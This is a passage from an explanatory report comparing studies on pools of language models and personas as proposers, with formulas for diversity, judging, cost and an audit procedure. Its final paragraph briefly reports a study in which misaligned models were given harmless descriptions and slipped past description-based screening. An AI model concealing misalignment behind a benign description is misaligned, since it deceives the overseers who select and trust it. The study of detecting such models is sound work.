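where $\bar W$ is the average dissimilarity between two answers by the same model and $\bar B$ the average between answers by different models. If Qwen's own answers have dissimilarity $W_Q$, the gain over Qwen alone is

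$$D_{\text{pool}} - W_Q = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)(\bar B - \bar W) + (\bar W - W_Q).$$

The first term is the benefit of combining models that differ. The second is positive whenever the other models are more varied on their own than Qwen is, and in that case replacing Qwen would also have raised the score. Nguyen and colleagues ran only Qwen by itself, so their results can't show how much of the 0.20 comes from each term.

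The samples were small too. The mixed pool produced about 50 answers per task, so Qwen wrote roughly ten, and the researchers cut the larger groups to match the smallest. They report no margins of error for these differences. The gap between 0.24 and 0.20 is too narrow to rank the two methods, though the gap for stories is wider.

Personas mattered less when people supplied the ideas. When a person wrote the ideas and the AI turned them into a hypothesis, personas added 0.06 and mixing models added 0.08. When the person also wrote the draft and the AI only finished it, personas added 0.02 and mixing added 0.12. Stories followed the same pattern, with personas adding 0.07 and mixing 0.11 in both arrangements. Perhaps people's own ideas already start each answer from a different place, as personas do. The remaining similarity would then come from the model's writing habits, which only another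 model would change.

In a separate check, the same researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without personas to ten open models with personas. Human annotators found 1.8 distinct groups of ideas per batch of 20 hypotheses from GPT-5.4, 7.2 from the ten models and 7.5 from people. But GPT-5.4 was not one of the ten, so the comparison changed the personas, the number of models and the models themselves at once.

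### Mixed models inside a discussion

In April 2026 Chen and colleagues mixed models at a different point, inside the discussion that leads to each proposal. Three agents discussed a topic in AI research and produced one written proposal. The researchers repeated the discussion many times on the same topic and computed the Vendi Score of the resulting proposals. In single-model groups, all three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. In mixed groups, the first ran on DeepSeek-V3, the second on GPT-4o and the third on Claude Sonnet 4.

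In their first test, Chen and colleagues used five topics and three sets of roles. With experts from different fields, mixing models raised the average score from 2.20 to 2.94 (34%). With a leader and two collaborators, the score rose from 2.29 to 2.62, though this gain could be chance ($p$ = 0.07). With three first-year doctoral students, it fell slightly, from 2.76 to 2.64. They concluded that mixing models helps where authority pushes a group toward agreement, and that groups of juniors are already as varied as they can be.

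Their second test contradicts the part about juniors. It used only the junior roles but covered 20 topics. The mixed groups scored 3.40, 24% higher than the 2.75 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were ahead on 19 of the topics.

Unequal sample sizes probably explain much of the conflict. In the first test, each mixed group produced 25 proposals per topic, while the single-model figures came from an earlier experiment with 50 per topic. Larger sets tend to get higher Vendi Scores. If every pair of proposals in a set had a cosine similarity of 0.82, a set of 25 would score 2.74 and a set of 50 would score 3.17. Similarity varies among real proposals, but the example shows that halving the set size can hide a gain this large.

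The first test also used different topics, comparing an average over five with an average over twenty. In another of the paper's experiments with DeepSeek-V3, scores for individual topics ranged from 2.60 to 3.51, so an unlucky choice of five could shift the average by several tenths. The 34% for the expert roles has the same two flaws. The smaller sets would make it too low, and the choice of topics could have pushed it either way. The second test is more trustworthy because it compared the same topics with equal numbers of proposals.

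Across all 20 topics, replacing the interdisciplinary expert personas with doctoral student personas in DeepSeek-V3 raised the score from 2.20 to 2.76, or 25%. Keeping the student personas and mixing in models from two other companies raised it another 24%. On this task, changing the prompt helped about as much as adding the other companies' models.

These results do not apply directly to a manager who collects one plan from each of several models. Every proposal from a mixed group came from the same three models in the same order, so the added variety must come from discussions that went in more directions, not from some proposals being GPT-4o's and others Claude's. The comparison leaves the same doubt as with Qwen, because DeepSeek-V3 was the only model tested alone. A group made up entirely of GPT-4o or Claude might also have been more varied than the DeepSeek-V3 group.

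### Personas, temperature and models that take turns

An experiment on questions about images adds temperature to the comparison. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking*, had three models of about 8 billion weights take turns writing a single answer. A program follows the writer's confidence, which is the average log probability $W$ of its last 16 tokens. Some models are habitually more confident than others, so the program standardises the figure for each model $m$:

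$$Z = \frac{W - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's confidence on earlier questions. When $Z$ falls below −0.3, all three models write the next 16 tokens, and the most confident one takes over.

The mixed pool answered 72.4% of 500 questions correctly. The researchers then tried two ways of getting variety from a single model, testing each with three models. When the model played a proponent, an opponent and a mediator, it scored between 64.8% and 70.2%. When it wrote three continuations at a raised temperature and kept the most confident one, it scored between 63.6% and 68.8%, which was 1 to 2 points lower than role-playing for each model.

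The temperature test is the closer match to the mixed pool, because in both cases the program chose the most confident of three continuations, though a higher temperature may itself lower accuracy. The role test changed more than the source of variety, because its agents argued and settled their differences instead of passing one answer along.

The rule for passing the answer along mattered as much as the mix of models. When the three models took over from one another in a fixed order, the mixed pool scored 69.0%, below the 70.2% that the best single model reached with roles. The full method beat that model by 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 questions, but each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how different the agents' reasoning was, so the experiment compares only the arrangements' accuracy.

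### Why variation in scores is not variety of ideas

A study from January 2026 seems to answer the question most neatly. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models 10 different prompts asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each combination 100 times. An automatic scorer rated every idea for originality from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average over its ideas. The researchers then split the score $Y$ of run $r$, with model $m$ and prompt $p$, into parts:

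$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}.$$

The overall mean is $\mu$, and the other terms are the effects of the model, the prompt, their interaction and random sampling. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and sampling for 11%.

The variance measures how much the scores differ, so it doesn't show that prompts and models contribute almost equally to a varied set of proposals. If one response lists ten garden uses and another lists ten musical instruments, and both average 3.5, the difference between them adds nothing to the variance. Two responses can also contain the same idea and get different scores, because the scorer tended to rate longer descriptions as more original.

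One of the ten prompts told the models to write each idea in a single sentence with no titles or colons. Average originality was 3.51, almost the same as the 3.49 with the plain prompt, but the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points because many models used the same phrasing. More than 100 ideas were exact copies of common suggestions, such as building a miniature greenhouse.

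The study also contains little evidence about personas. Only one prompt was a persona, "the most creative person on the planet", and it was the same in every session that used it. It raised the average score to 3.89, but a prompt that suggested thinking across art, survival and science fiction, with no persona, reached 3.88. The effect also varied greatly by model, from 3.52 to 4.39 for Grok 4.1 but only from 3.39 to 3.51 for Llama 3.3. Four of the ten prompts were small edits such as added typing errors, so a different selection would have produced a different percentage. The results of Haase and colleagues can help a designer who wants each proposal to be original, but they do not show how to make proposals differ from one another.

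### Spread and correctness favour different pools

The table brings the five comparisons together. "Spread" covers only measures of how different the answers were.

| Study | What varied | Spread | Accuracy or quality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Personas, models, both or neither | $K^*$ on ARC: neither 1.20, personas 1.35, models 1.25, both 1.52 | Best voting accuracy: neither 65.5%, personas 66.0%, models 71.5%, both 76.9% | Baseline is the average single model, not the best |
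| Nguyen and colleagues | Personas, then added models | Gain as a share of the human level: hypotheses 0.24, then 0.20; stories 0.31, then 0.15 | Not separated by source of variety | No mixed pool without personas; only Qwen ran alone |
| Chen and colleagues | Models within three-agent discussions | Vendi Score: experts 2.20 to 2.94 (5 topics); juniors 2.75 to 3.40 (20 topics) | No right answers to score | Unequal samples in the five-topic test; only DeepSeek-V3 ran alone |
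| Liu and colleagues | Roles, temperature or models | Not measured | Roles 64.8–70.2%, temperature 63.6–68.8%, mixed models 72.4% | The agents also cooperated in different ways |
| Haase and colleagues | Ten prompts, twelve models | Not part of the main result | Share of variance in originality: prompts 36%, models 41% | One persona among ten prompts; one task |

Personas do well in studies that measured spread and poorly in studies that measured correctness. A hypothetical example shows how the same pool of agents can score well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose each of three models does badly on a different third of the questions, answering 30% of those correctly and 70% of the rest. Fifteen agents that vote and all run on one model will get 95% of the easier questions right but only 5% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. If five agents run on each model instead, every question is hard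 for five voters and easier for ten, and the vote is right about 71% of the time.

If the fifteen agents on one model are given fifteen personas that make them argue in different terms but leave them right just as often, their arguments lie further apart in meaning and $K^*$ rises. The vote is still right 65% of the time. Voting helps when the agents are weak on different questions, so explaining the same wrong answer in more ways doesn't help.

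Judges, unlike voters, need only one good plan in the set. Suppose one model proposes the ward-bed plan 1% of the time, and a bed manager persona raises that to 5%. Fifteen agents voting would almost never choose the plan in either case, so a study like Yang and colleagues' would show no gain. But the chance that at least one of the fifteen proposes it rises from 14% to 54%. The voting results may therefore understate how much personas can help a hospital manager.

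They may also overstate the need for a mixed pool. In the invented example, where a model is right 30% of the time on its hard questions, fifteen attempts by that model would include a right answer more than 99% of the time. Adding other models helps a good judge mainly on questions where the first model has almost no chance. None of the five studies counted how often a set contained at least one good answer, which would have shown how common such questions are.

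## When one strong model does better than a mixed pool

A mixed pool usually contains models of unequal ability. Suppose the hospital manager's best model writes a workable plan 60% of the time, and another company's model does so 30% of the time. Six plans from the best model will include 3.6 workable ones on average, while three from each model will include 2.7. The mixed set may contain an idea that the best model would never produce, but it also gives the judges more bad plans to reject.

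### Six answers from the best model

In a "mixture of agents", several proposers answer a request, and an aggregator model reads their answers and writes a combined one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept the same aggregator and replaced six different open models with six samples from the strongest of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4, the mixed pool won 59.1% of comparisons and the single-model pool won 65.7%. The six models varied widely in quality, with the strongest winning 53.1% on its own and the weakest 25.4%.

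Li and colleagues next gave mixing a better chance by using three small models, each the best of the three at one task: general knowledge, predicting what code does, or competition mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposals. On each task, six samples from the task's best model beat the best mixture, by 0.1 points on general knowledge, 3.8 on code and 0.8 on mathematics. But choosing that model requires knowing in advance which one suits the task. When they used one model for all three tasks, it averaged 59.7, and two of the 13 mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9 and 60.0.

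To measure the balance, they ran about 70 pools per task with different models and temperatures, and fitted

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma,$$

where $t$ is the final accuracy, $q$ is the proposers' average accuracy and $d$ is the Vendi Score of their answers, with $q$ and $d$ on a common scale. Both helped, but a typical step in quality was worth 1.4 times as much as a typical step in variety on general knowledge, 1.7 times on mathematics and 3.2 times on code.

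Mixing did best when the added model was about as good as the first. After 30 samples from one model, adding an equally accurate model raised accuracy on general knowledge by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. But mixing equally accurate models did not always beat using one of them alone. In a pool of six proposals, taking three from each of the two equal models scored 70.7%, while taking all six from a single model scored 69.0% for one and 71.3% for the other.

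### How good the judge has to be

Li and colleagues' aggregator blended the answers, whereas the manager's judges choose one plan. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a formula for that case. Let $M$ be the average quality of a pool's proposals, $O$ the expected quality of its best one, and $s$ the judge's skill, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best. The chosen proposal then has expected quality

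$$Q = sO + (1-s)M.$$

If the best model alone averages $\mu$, the mixed pool does better only when the judge's skill exceeds

$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

Suppose the best model's plans average 70 out of 100, the mixed pool's plans average 60, and the best plan in the mixed pool averages 80. Then $s^*$ is 0.5, so a judge halfway between random and perfect who picks from the mixed pool only matches the best model's average.

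The formula assumes that repeated answers from one model are equally good, so the judge gains nothing by choosing among them. If the best of several plans by the strong model averages 74 instead of 70, a pool of its plans yields $70 + 4s$, and the mixed pool does better only if the judge's skill is above 0.625.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also ran an experiment with 42 tasks, from debugging to ethics policy. They scored each pool by how often judges preferred its final answer to a single answer from Claude Opus, so a score of 0.5 means no gain. In some pools the scoring judges had also picked the final answer, so they repeated the scoring with independent judges.

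| Pool | How the pool reached one answer | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Same three models | The models voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Same three models | A model blended the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three answers from Opus | Judges chose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges chose | 0.929 | 0.726 |

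The mixed pool did better only when judges chose the answer. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because one of the two independent judges was itself a Gemini model. Only Opus was tested as a single-model pool, so a pool of GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone might also have beaten it. The result in the last row is surprising because Haiku is weaker than the GPT-5.4 it replaced. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot, but they had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

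### What other recent tests found

Weak proposers usually made results worse when a model had to combine the answers. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, built pools from Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion weights. With large proposers and a large aggregator, accuracy on hard academic questions was 71.4%. Using a small model only as the aggregator lowered accuracy to 69.6%, while using small models only as the proposers lowered it to 52.9%. Three large proposers scored 70.1%, and a pool with two small ones added scored 67.5% despite running more rounds, though that difference is within the margin of error.

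Personas can lower quality too. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave 23 small models eccentric personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and had three copies of each model debate. Near-identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the four tasks with clear answers. Very different personas recovered part of the loss. In teams of different models, accuracy rose with the members' ability but not with their variety.

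The results for forecasting conflict. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a November benchmark, the average forecast of four models had an error of 0.219, against 0.217 for the best single model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions drew on four models. They explain the benefit with an identity for the forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_B$ of an event, their average $\bar p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0:

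$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - \bar p)^2.$$

The average forecast is never less accurate than its members are on average, and its advantage over that average grows as they disagree more. It can still be less accurate than the best member.

Aitchison and colleagues' result is also weaker than it looks. They picked the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, and they allowed at most three forecasts per model, so no team could consist of a single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the best five-model vote scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. The researchers also chose that team on the test questions, and they treat the gain as an upper limit.

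Mixing models has a clearer advantage when a program can check the proposals, because good ones are then easy to recognise. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, used 11 optimisation tasks with exact scoring. Teams built on Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini alone each scored zero on at least one task, but a team of all three never did. In a controlled check on three tasks, mixing added 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without one task, where GPT-4o gave the same high-scoring answer every time, the gain fell to 0.014. So most of that gain came from one model having an answer that the others lacked. Proposals also became more alike as soon as the models read one another's full solutions.

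### Voting, judging and routing need different kinds of variety

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of choosing a pool of up to 20 models from a set of 23. The selection criteria included size, family, accuracy, a language model's advice, and how much the models differed in which questions they got right or in their wrong answers. They tested the pools on three sets of hard science questions: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and FrontierScience.

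If the system had always used a correct answer when the pool had one, larger pools would have scored better, and pools of accurate models would have scored best. In practice, larger pools nearly always did worse, and most pools scored below their own best member.

Each way of combining the models failed for a different reason. A router picks one model before any of them answers, so it needs models that succeed on different questions and a way to predict from the question which one to pick. Pools of models chosen for answering different questions correctly did best with a router, though they rarely beat their best member. Choosing models by their advertised speciality would not have helped, because physics and chemistry versions of a Llama model were no better in their own fields than the general version.

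Those differences hurt a majority vote, because if only one model in five knows the answer to each question, the right answer gets one vote in five. Voting needs several models to get the same question right and the others to give different wrong answers. Pools chosen for variety had some of the largest losses under voting, and the majority vote in the Colombian law benchmark also did worse than the best single model.

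A judge can succeed when only one answer in the set is right, but it has to recognise that answer. With a judge, pools chosen for accuracy gained about 2 points on FrontierScience, less than 1 on GPQA, and nothing on Humanity's Last Exam. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the second-best model in the study, and a stronger judge might have produced larger gains.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the only pools to beat their best member came from a single model family. This is weak evidence for pooling models from the same family, because those pools had only two to five models and Marjanović and colleagues compared each pool with its own best member. A pool of two Gemma models can beat the better of the two and still do worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested. Sampling one model several times was a strong alternative. The best single-model score on that exam was 29.4% with one attempt, 32.2%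 with a vote over five attempts, and 36.5% when the judge picked from five attempts.

### When another proposer is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these results. Adding a proposer pays when

$$u \times r \times V > c + b.$$

Here $u$ is the chance that only the new proposer supplies a good option, $r$ is the chance that the judges then recognise it, and $V$ is how much better that option is than what the hospital would otherwise do. The cost of running the proposer is $c$, and $b$ is the loss from its bad proposals, including the effort of judging them and the harm when the judges pick one by mistake.

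Suppose a good plan is worth \$200,000 to the hospital and the judges recognise a good plan half the time. Running the model costs \$5, and reading its plan costs \$300 in staff time. In one case in 200, the new plan is bad but persuasive and displaces a good one, an average loss of \$1,000 per plan. The total cost is \$1,305, so the proposer is worth running if $u$ exceeds 1,305 / (0.5 × 200,000), or 1.3%.

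The earlier beta-binomial example, with a 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, gives plausible values for $u$. Adding a third proposer lowers the chance that all miss from 12% to 8.8%, so the third supplies the only good option in 3.2% of cases. The fourth does so in 1.8% and the fifth in 1.1%, so the manager should stop at four. If the judges recognised a good plan only a quarter of the time, $u$ would have to exceed 2.6%, and the manager should stop at three.

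The left side of the rule does not include a proposer's average quality, so a weak model can be worth including if it sometimes has the only good plan and its other plans take little effort to reject. Better judging makes every proposer more valuable, so a manager who doubts the judges should probably improve them before adding models.

### Auditing a pool of proposers

The manager has to estimate $u$, $r$ and $b$ from tests, using cases with known good options and known dangers, such as the planted case files described earlier, and past hospital projects whose results are known. Half of the cases should be used to choose the pool and the other half only to check it. Otherwise the audit would overstate the chosen pool's performance, as in the forecasting and bioengineering studies.

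Each candidate then works through the first half alone, and graders mark the plans blind, as in the earlier test. A second batch of plans from the strongest model should again be included as a control. A candidate solves a case if its plan contains a good option and avoids the danger. The manager counts the cases each candidate solves and, more importantly, the cases only that candidate solves.

An invented audit of 200 cases shows why removal has to go one step at a time.

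| Candidate | Cases solved | Solved by no other candidate | Same count after removing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 158 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 160 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 129 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 160 | 0 | removed |

B and D solve the same cases, so removing either one alone loses none, but removing both would lose ten. C is the weakest candidate, but it solves nine cases that no other candidate solves. Its $u$ is therefore 4.5%, although a sample this small is consistent with values from about 2% to 8%.

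Aitchison and colleagues use a similar measure, replaceability, which is the difference in score between the best team and the best team without a given model. Grok 4 was third in accuracy but the hardest to replace. Excluding it lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100, while excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams picked for both quality and differences in errors beat teams picked for quality alone.

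The manager should also test the judges by showing them the full sets of plans without names, including cases where only one candidate found a good option. The share of those cases in which the judges choose that option estimates $r$. The manager should also count how often adding a candidate's plans changes the judges' choice from a good one to a bad one, which gives most of $b$. The manager then removes candidates that fail the rule one at a time, starting with the least useful, and compares the remaining pool with the strongest model on the second half of the cases, using the same number of plans from each side.

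The manager should repeat the audit whenever a developer updates one of the models, because the update may fill a gap that another proposer was covering or open a new one. The developer's description of a model cannot replace the audit. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave misaligned models harmless descriptions and mixed them into a pool of candidates. Choosing by description screened them out hardly better than chance, while having a language model interview each candidate worked best. Each audit should also include some new cases, because the old ones may have entered the models' training data.
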